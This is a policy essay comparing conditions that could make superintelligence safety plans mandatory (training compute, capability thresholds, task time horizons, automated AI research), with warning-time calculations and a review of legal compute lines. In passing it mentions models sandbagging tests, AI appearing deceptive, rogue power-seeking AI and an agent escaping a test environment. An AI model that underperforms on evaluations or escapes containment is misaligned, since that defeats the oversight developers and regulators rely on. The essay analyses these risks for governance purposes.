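# When a superintelligence safety plan should become mandatory: comparing the proposed triggers

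## What a planning trigger is and how to judge one

A planning trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges an AI developer to have a superintelligence safety plan once it is met. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The plan is the developer's written account of how it will keep its AI systems safe as they approach and reach that level, including when it will stop. The hardest part of designing a trigger is choosing the condition.

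Developers already talk in roughly these terms. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two want AI companies to show they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check the safeguards, or what would happen to a company that ignored the threshold.

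Outside reviewers think poorly of companies' preparation so far. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to early June. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade for existential safety, a D+, and six companies failed. One of the graders, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Euronews (2025), covering the previous edition, reported that no company had a testable plan for keeping humans in control. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so readers may want to discount the grades somewhat, although an independent panel awarded them.

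A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's published policy tying capability thresholds to safeguards. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report which tests it ran, the results and which safeguards it added.

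In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of the company's framework. OpenAI responded with tighter security for its research environments, more monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and more alignment research. These are safeguards, and a threshold of this kind does not require the company to write down how it plans to get from Astra to superintelligence.

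### From tripwires to planning triggers

The planning trigger comes from the "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank where he was then a visiting scholar. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment or development if it needs time to do so. Karnofsky called X the tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The mitigations are that no determined user can get such advice out of the model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, credited the idea to Karnofsky, the evaluation group METR, the researcher Paul Christiano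 and the UK government.

A second paper asked where the tripwires should go. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six: two on chemical and biological weapons, two on cyber operations, one on persuasion and one on AI research itself. He wanted each tripwire to

- connect to a plausible threat;
- call for mitigations that are hard to put in place;
- involve very high potential damage (as a guide, a non-trivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion);
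- be specific enough to guide the design of a test;
- concern a capability that might arrive fairly soon.

Karnofsky disclosed in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The criteria do not obviously favour either company.

A tripwire requires safeguards, while a planning trigger requires a plan for them, so the planning trigger has to come earlier. Safeguards must work by the time the dangerous capability exists, and before then somebody must write the plan, somebody else must find the holes in it, and the developer must build what it prescribes. Some of that work is slow. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and interpretability teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for just the next level of its framework. *Planning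 for Extreme AI Risks*, an essay from early 2025, lists security features built into AI chips among the measures with long lead times, because a developer has to negotiate them with hardware companies and then harden them before production.

Karnofsky wrote that by the time AI can dramatically speed up AI progress, it might be important to have a plan for avoiding and detecting "rogue" behaviour, meaning AI that seeks power for goals of its own, and that ideally a wide consensus of alignment researchers would back the plan. This also implies that companies must be required to write the plan before AI reaches that tripwire, because the plan is already due by then.

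This loosens the criterion, one of five, that a tripwire capability must be dangerous in itself. A planning trigger can be harmless as long as it reliably comes before the danger. For example, a large amount of computation is not dangerous in itself, but reaching that amount could still be a good time to require a plan.

The contents of such a plan are less settled than those of a safety framework. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is one attempt, written for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Its author distinguishes it from a safety framework, describing it as a rough playbook for deciding what to do that is not meant to be enforceable or to justify the company to outsiders. Magma scales up quickly and spends most of its safety effort on preparation until AI makes AI software research about three times faster. It then steers towards one of three outcomes: handing research over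 to trustworthy AI, a long pause coordinated with competitors, or slowing down alone and letting others overtake it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by outside researchers, is a plan for the whole world, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. A developer could not carry it out alone and would still have to account for its own conduct.

### Three views on when a plan is due

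One group thinks a plan should be mandatory now, and many of its members think a plan would not be enough. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an international ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), mainly because no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI vastly smarter than people. He argues that a ban is enforceable today because advanced chips come from a very narrow supply chain and large data centres show up on satellite images. Better algorithms and hardware may shrink the resources needed to build such AI within a few years, and monitoring would then fail. On this argument, waiting makes a ban harder to enforce even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime. In a later article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another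 warning shot".

In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, wants countries to press companies to limit the use of AI to build better AI until research has made it safe. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, wrote in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that he had signed a call for prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and widespread public consent. Both positions are conditional too, but they reverse the burden of proof by restricting development until there is evidence of safety, whereas a trigger lets it continue until there is evidence of danger.

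At the other extreme, some people think detailed plans are premature because nobody yet knows what the systems will look like. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, compared the debate on existential risk to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". His point is reasonable, because engineers make a machine safe by studying its parts and how they fail, and in 1920 there was no turbojet to study. Similarly, the Marketing AI Institute reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asked how anyone can prove superintelligence safe without first building it.

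Some people who worry a great deal about AI provide evidence for this view. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* says it is hard to specify what Magma should do after the threefold speed-up, which is when a plan would matter most. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. And if AI takes over much of AI research, development methods may change quickly, as Karnofsky expected, so a plan based on today's models could be obsolete by the time it was needed. Writing a plan early could still be useful, because a company that tries and fails to say how it would control a superintelligent system learns something, and so do its regulators.

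The Carnegie Endowment primer called if-then commitments an "appealing compromise" between people who think a dangerous capability could be imminent and people who think it is far off or will never come. The first group expects the trigger to be met soon, while the second expects the commitment to require little beyond the testing. They can sign the same text without agreeing on dates.

Some developers also favor a middle course. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation under five headings, which are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The headings do not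 include a written plan for superintelligence.

This compromise is harder to reach for plans, though, than for safeguards. For safeguards, it settles a disagreement about when a capability will arrive. LeCun's objection is about when the knowledge needed to write a plan will arrive, and a trigger answers it only if the systems that exist when it takes effect are close enough to the dangerous ones to plan around. The trigger has to come late enough for the plan to have real content and early enough for the developer to carry it out, and there may be no such moment.

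The other worry is that people move triggers as they approach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions that someone in 2020 might have set for a pause, such as AI that appears deceptive, AI that breaks out of containment in a toy example, and AI with some ability to act as an agent. All of these have happened, and development continued. Those commitments are hypothetical, so nobody broke them. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped actual pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines.

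A duty to plan may hold up better than a duty to pause because it burdens a company less. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a test environment and, as Constantin reported, that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Writing a plan takes some senior staff time. That lighter burden also makes it easy to comply by writing a bad plan, so much depends on who reads the plan and what they can do if it is inadequate.

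### Four candidates

Four conditions are serious contenders for X.

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The trigger would fire when a training run passes a stated number, which the developer can estimate before the run begins.
- A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability in a harmful domain, such as biological weapons or hacking, at which a safety framework demands stronger safeguards. The trigger would borrow a threshold that companies already test for and attach a duty to plan to it.
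- The time horizon is the length of task, in hours a skilled human would need, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. The trigger would fire when that length reaches a chosen figure, say a working month.
- The automation of AI research covers both how much of the work AI does and how far this speeds up progress. A drafter could start from Karnofsky's tripwire, which is AI that does the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or that dramatically accelerates progress compared with 2022–2024.

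### Three tests for a trigger

A trigger is **measurable** if two independent parties would reach the same verdict on whether it has been met, within a known margin of error. Much existing language fails this test. Two auditors can look at the same data and disagree on whether an acceleration is "dramatic". The Future of Life Institute index advises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. Adding a number only partly solves the problem, because the trigger must also specify what is being measured. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, a threefold speed-up of AI software research corresponds to perhaps a 1.5-fold speed-up of AI progress overall, so a trigger defined only as "3x" could be met at two very different times, depending on which speed-up it refers to.

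Tests of ability also err in both directions. A model may look weak because the testers prompted it badly or denied it useful tools, and it may look strong because it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky proposed backing up cheap tests with "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. These are slow and expensive, but they measure dangerous abilities much more directly. Even with them, a developer can probably never rule out a capability completely, so the drafter must say whether an unclear result counts as crossing the trigger. For a planning trigger, it seems fairly clear that it should, because a false alarm produces a document too early, while a miss leaves the company without one.

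**Warning time** is the interval between someone recognising that the trigger has been crossed and the developer needing the plan. Any detection lag, the delay between the condition coming true and anyone establishing it, shortens that interval. The Magma essay assumes that vastly superhuman AI might follow within a year of AI automating AI software research. If that is right, a trigger set at full automation could leave less than a year to notice the crossing, write and review the plan, and build what it requires.

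A trigger can leave too little time to act. Westover compares this danger to a driver who waits to brake until near a cliff edge. The driver may go over even knowing exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover was writing about a different policy, under which auditors can halt a company that fails to show its model is safe, but the comparison also applies to planning triggers. If AI has already met a trigger's condition, the trigger gives no warning, and adopting it means the plan is due today.

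**Who could game the trigger, and how easily?** The developer is the most obvious party, and its easiest method is usually to test half-heartedly. The model may also sandbag, which means performing below its real ability in a test. A rival that never accepted the rule can ignore it, which is why the Carnegie Endowment primer allowed early voluntary commitments an escape clause for when a company outside the system is close to building something more capable. A developer could abuse that clause by falsely claiming that such a rival exists.

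How much a company loses by avoiding a trigger matters as much as who might try to avoid it. Avoiding a limit on training compute may mean accepting a worse model, while rewriting a voluntary policy does little harm beyond some damage to the company's reputation. The Future of Life Institute index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the company's own Safety Advisory Group, and finds that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to deployment decisions. A drafter should therefore treat the rules for amending and overriding a trigger as part of the trigger, because a company that can change the threshold when it gets there can avoid the trigger without cheating on the test.

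## Working out how much warning a plan needs

A drafter can put numbers on warning time before choosing a trigger, and the numbers rule out some choices straight away. The calculation is a subtraction:

usable warning = (time from crossing to danger) − (detection lag) − (time to declare the crossing)

The result has to exceed the time it takes to write the plan and put it into effect. If it doesn't, the trigger comes too late, even if people can measure it precisely.

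The time to danger is the least certain term, partly because people mean different things by danger. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about existential risk expect human-level AI very soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. Two drafters could agree about the technology and still place the danger years apart. A planning trigger could sensibly define danger as the point at which AI can do AI research without human researchers, because progress may then be too fast for anyone still writing a plan to keep up.

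Estimates of that date are now close. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, is less sure, and puts AI as good as the best human AI researchers a couple of years away, possibly only a couple of months. Many others remain sceptical, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in his survey of reactions, *Quickly, There's No Time*.

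### How long detecting and declaring take

There is at least one real measurement of detection lag. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days later. If the models had crossed the threshold, the lag was at least 113 days, since they could have done so before 15 July.

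This was also a favourable case, because Anthropic cooperated and, according to Patel, METR spent three months embedded in the company. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report appeared on 8 May, at least ten weeks after the report. The lag may well grow, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A compute trigger largely avoids this problem.

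Declaring that a threshold has been crossed takes more time, because somebody has to read the evidence and decide. There is no good data on how long this takes for AI thresholds. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the dated safety goals that the company has finished or changed, provides a rough stand-in. Anthropic completed an internal report on data retention on 29 March 2026 and announced on 5 May, 37 days later, that it would set no further goal on the subject. That decision was internal and required little of the company. A regulator declaring a crossing against a developer's wishes would probably need longer, particularly if it could not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

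### How long writing and building take

The same archive and Anthropic's current roadmap give dates for several pieces of work that a superintelligence safety plan would resemble or contain.

| Work at Anthropic | Goal set | Finished or due | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on data retention | 19 Feb 2026 | finished 29 Mar 2026 | 1.2 |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 19 Oct 2026 | due 15 Dec 2026 | 1.9 |
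| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 19 Oct 2026 | due 15 Jan 2027 | 2.9 |
| Policy roadmap for governments | 19 Feb 2026 | finished by 8 Jul 2026 | 4.6 |
| Prototype and inventory for extreme security | 2 Apr 2026 | finished 30 Sep 2026 | 5.9 |
| Automated search for ways round the safeguards | 19 Feb 2026 | finished 6 Oct 2026 | 7.5 |
| General security hardening | by 5 May 2026 | due 1 Jul 2027 | at least 13.9 |

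Documents take one to five months to produce, while working systems take six months to over a year. A company can therefore produce a plan fairly quickly and still be far from having carried it out. Even the hardening goal requires only "a strong majority" of a list of improvements.

These figures probably make the process look better than it is, since Anthropic chose the goals itself and could pick ones it expected to meet. The search for ways around the safeguards finished almost three months early, but the security inventory slipped from 15 May to 30 September because Anthropic moved the staff to general hardening. The team also did little on physical security. The parts of a safety plan need the same people, so a drafter should not assume they can all proceed at once.

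Even developers find some lead times hard to estimate. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which cut research systems off from the internet, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation soon.

The framework on pace is the closest thing in the table to a superintelligence plan. Anthropic wants to give policymakers options in case automated research makes progress too fast for governance or safety work. It expects to publish them on 15 January 2027, or to explain why it decided against a proposal. Anthropic estimates that full automation of large research teams is plausible from about the same time, so policymakers may have little time to act on the options.

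Legislation is slower. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start. If those 18 months began this month, they would end in mid-2028. A drafter who puts a trigger into law has to add this delay to the warning time, because crossing the trigger creates no duty until the law is in force.

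### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that when AI meets the trigger's condition, danger is 24 months away at the old pace of progress. If the pace doubles at that point and stays there, danger is only 24 ÷ 2 = 12 months away.

Now suppose that the pace starts at double and itself doubles every six months. After t months it is 2 × 2^(t/6) times the old pace. Adding up the progress from the crossing to month t gives, in months of old-pace progress,

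(12 / ln 2) × (2^(t/6) − 1)

Danger arrives when this equals 24, so 2^(t/6) = 1 + 2 ln 2 ≈ 2.386, and t = 6 × log₂(2.386) ≈ 7.5 months. As a check, progress in the first six months averages just under three times the old pace and covers about 17 of the 24 months. By then the pace is four times the old one, so the remaining seven months' worth of progress takes about a month and a half.

Subtracting 3.7 months for detection (METR's 113 days) and 1.2 for the declaration (Anthropic's 37 days) gives the usable warning.

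| Pace after the crossing | Months to danger | Usable warning, months |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 | 19.1 |
| Steadily doubled | 12 | 7.1 |
| Doubled, then doubling every six months | 7.5 | 2.6 |

A demanding plan might take as long to write as Anthropic's policy roadmap and as long to carry out as its security hardening, 18.5 months in total. That fits at the old pace, with less than three weeks to spare, but is far too long at either faster pace. A lighter plan, with 2.9 months of writing and 7.5 of building, needs 10.4 months, which is also too long at both faster paces. Overlapping the writing and building would help, but in the compounding case there isn't enough time even to write the plan.

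Delay also matters more when progress is fast. Detection and declaration take 4.9 months in every row of the table, but in the compounding case AI advances as far in that time as it would in about 13 months at the old pace, which is more than half the distance to danger.

The doubled starting pace comes from METR's estimate for Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. Across that range, danger is 18.5 to 8 months away if the pace stays steady, and 9.9 to 5.7 months away if it doubles every six months. Slower compounding changes the result less than one might expect. If the pace starts at double and takes a year to double again, danger is 9.1 months away.

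The pace may not compound at all. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) includes an extrapolation that reaches superintelligence within a year by assuming compounding, but calls it naive. The essay explains that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the doubled pace. A drafter who finds this persuasive should use the steadily doubled row, where the lighter plan still fails.

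Triggers based on acceleration itself do worst in the example, because much of the warning time has passed before they fire. Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, as Cotra describes it, is a doubling of the earlier pace, so a drafter who borrows it can't count on the warning time in the old-pace row. Somebody also has to observe the faster pace for long enough to be sure of it. METR's public measurement covers the twelve months to October 2026, and in the example, progress at a doubled pace reaches the danger point in twelve months. Using less data would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

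### What the forecasting record says about margin

All of this assumes the 24 months is known. In practice, it would be a forecast, and AI has mostly progressed faster than recent forecasts predicted.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd made the broadest comparison of predictions with events, covering 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

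Some of the forecasts were far off. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem like those in the Millennium Prize in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

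Forecasts also went out of date quickly. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put the overall speed-up from AI at about 1.2 times, with takeoff around two years away in the AI Futures Project's default model. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a mid-January forecast of task lengths looked clearly too conservative by early March. Even Lifland and colleagues, who are among the most bullish forecasters, called the acceleration METR found "very unexpected".

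However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly close. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a hacking benchmark, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Todd also found that most forecasters had rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So people can forecast AI reasonably well a year ahead, and they have been better at predicting its economic effects than its abilities. This gives little reassurance to a drafter who needs to know several years ahead when AI will be able to do research.

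Better evidence might not settle the matter either. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in pace before 2029. They defined this as two years bringing as much growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The researchers then asked them to suppose that AI was beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%.

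The two groups remained far apart on what would follow. Superforecasters gave each of four extreme outcomes for society a median probability below 0.5%, while experts gave each more than 18%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The study is only suggestive, because it had 18 participants and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Still, it gives little reason to hope that everyone will agree on how much time is left before danger once a trigger fires.

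Given this record, a reasonable rule is to halve the median estimate of the time to danger before subtracting anything from it. Most forecasters on the panel that Todd joined in August 2025 expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April 2026. If their forecasts date from about August 2025, an event they expected in 16 months took eight. The FrontierMath miss was much larger, and the 2025 benchmark misses were smaller. A drafter whose estimate already allows for a faster pace should cut it by less than half, to avoid counting the acceleration twice.

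Including detection and declaration, the lighter plan needs 15.3 months of warning and the demanding one needs 23.4. Doubling these figures, which is the same as halving the forecast, sets the trigger at the point when the median forecaster expects danger to be two and a half to four years away. Anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 has to conclude that the plan is overdue.

### Firing too early

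A serious drawback of a four-year margin is that the trigger can fire too early and produce a plan for the wrong systems. A plan that is four years old today dates from December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. The people who wrote it would have known little about AI agents that work for hours on their own, let alone ones that break out of test environments.

Even plans for the near future can go out of date within months. Between February and October 2026, Anthropic dropped a routine check of its training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It also broadened a project on "provable inference", a way of proving which model produced an output, after deciding that the original idea was too narrow. Both changes were sensible, and they involved systems that the company knew well.

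A premature plan wastes a little staff time, but the false assurance it creates is worse, because a company with an obsolete plan on file can say it has met its duty, and a trigger that has already fired will not fire again. If C is the total harm from a premature plan and L the harm from a late one, the trigger should fire now when the chance that waiting would be too late exceeds C/L. If L is a hundred times C, any chance above 1% is enough. People who share the superforecasters' view of extreme outcomes will put L much lower than people who share the experts' view, and may reasonably prefer to wait.

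The early and late risks affect different parts of a plan, though. Security hardening takes longest and depends least on how future models work, so a company loses little by starting it years ahead. The argument that a particular system is safe depends almost entirely on that system, so a company cannot usefully finish it early. An early trigger should therefore require the slow work immediately, plus a first draft of the rest and fixed dates for revising it. Those dates need to be close together because danger arrives in less than eight months in the compounding example, while the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows gaps of about 13 and 16 months between the policy's first three major versions.

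## Using training compute as the trigger

A trigger that takes effect years before danger needs a condition that can be checked early. Training compute is the easiest to check because a developer can report a planned run before the model exists. The other three candidates depend on what AI can already do, and nobody can test a model before it is trained.

### How to count it

A dense model uses all of its parameters (its weights) on every token, which is a word or part of a word. For such a model, the usual estimate is

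training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the weights. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats an official example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches the official figure. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the parameters in use are counted.

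Developers can also estimate training compute from hardware use. In another of the official examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, roughly half the chip's rated speed. An inspector who knows only how many chips a company used, and for how long, can therefore calculate an upper limit on the run's compute.

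Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the estimate in Epoch AI's list of large models. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than half the threshold of 10^26 used in California and New York. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of that size.

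The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, even if the developer then discards it. A drafter should say whether discarded attempts count, because otherwise two honest engineers could report quite different totals.

### The lines in law and in proposals

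| Rule | Line, FLOP | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the European Commission and manage the risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A brief transparency report; also a published safety framework if the company's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Much the same as in California |
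| Proposed international agreement | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring of the training run |
| Proposed international agreement | 10^24 | Prohibition of the training run |

The EU threshold comes from the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as of 27 July 2026) and applies to the cumulative compute used for training. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

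California's statute counts compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, according to AGORA's unofficial archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to a company that has started a training run and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold, even if the run isn't finished. The New York State Senate's amended text has the same threshold and counting rule, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

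Legislators did not write any of these thresholds as a trigger for superintelligence. The European Commission says it meant its 10^25 threshold to capture the most advanced models at the time. California's law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Such an incident could happen if a model escaped its developer's control, so the law is relevant to superintelligence, but a company can comply without explaining how it would keep a superintelligent system safe.

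The last two rows of the table do come from people worried about superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their agreement would prohibit any new training run as large as that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They set the limit low because, as they admit, nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous.

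Others who want a ban set the threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight international proposals, four of which give numbers. The lowest threshold for a ban is 10^24, from Scher and colleagues, and the highest is 10^27, in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals. People with broadly the same aim disagree by a factor of a thousand, which suggests that a drafter can't look up the right number.

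### Most of the lines are already behind the leading developers

Epoch AI's last detailed count, from mid-2025, found 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it could not rule out. It listed two above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, although it called the Opus figure speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It also reported at least 324 models above 10^23 as of May 2025, so a threshold as low as those in the proposed agreement would cover hundreds of models.

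The drafters of the EU's code of practice did not plan for numbers like these. In *AI Act Documents* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), they say they assumed that only about five to 15 companies would face the duties for systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported in February that the Commission's priorities included a review of the threshold. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, and the threshold in the July text is still 10^25.

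The leading developers have already exceeded all of these compute thresholds, so a drafter could name the developers and a date instead of adopting one.

A threshold that no training run has crossed yet would have to be higher, perhaps 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's projection assumes that the compute used in the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. Starting from Grok-3's release in February 2025, that trend passes 10^27 around August 2025 and 10^28 around February 2027. However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, so the largest runs may be well below the trend. A drafter would have to ask the developers how large their current runs are before picking a number.

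Anyone with access to a developer's records can measure training compute accurately, but outsiders can only estimate it roughly. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate compute for models whose true compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for one DeepSeek model. It estimated that Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which falls on both sides of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

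### What a fixed number means a year later

The bigger weakness is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and researchers disagree widely about how fast. In an article on software progress, Epoch AI found published estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Scher works, gives an estimate that would halve the compute needed every two months.

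Suppose a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today just reaches the capability at which a plan should become mandatory. The middle column below shows how much compute it would take to train a model with the same capability two years from now.

The right-hand column shows how far below the danger point the trigger must be, in effective compute, to give 11.6 months of warning. The lighter plan in the earlier example needs that long because declaring the crossing takes 1.2 months, and writing and carrying out the plan takes 10.4. This total assumes that detection takes no time because the developer reports the run in advance. The column assumes that the largest runs also grow 4.6 times a year.

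| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute for the same capability in two years | Distance below danger for 11.6 months' warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | 9× |
| 10× | 10^24 | 40× |
| 50× | 4 × 10^22 | 190× |

At the highest estimated rate, the compute needed to train a model with that capability would fall in two years below 10^23 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose. The right-hand column is useful only to someone who knows how much compute is dangerous. A drafter who guessed that figure correctly and set the trigger at one-fortieth of it would get about 20 months of warning at the lowest rate and eight at the highest.

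The law could address this by adjusting the threshold on a schedule. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold has to come down as training becomes more efficient, but Epoch AI notes in its projection that regulators must either cope with a great many models or raise the threshold. For a planning trigger, lowering it makes more sense, with a separate test of company size to exclude small firms. The schedule would still depend on a guess about how fast efficiency will improve. If the law divided the threshold by three every year and efficiency rose tenfold each year, the threshold would be about 11 times too high after two years. If the trigger were instead defined in effective compute, which adjusts for efficiency, auditors would have to estimate the efficiency gains themselves, and two of them could disagree about whether a company had crossed the threshold.

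There is some evidence that drift matters less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. Most of the measured gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older network design, with the transformers used in today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over ten years could be as little as 20-fold. If this is right, a developer can't get frontier results from a small run just by using the latest methods, and a large run remains a fairly good sign that a developer is close to the frontier.

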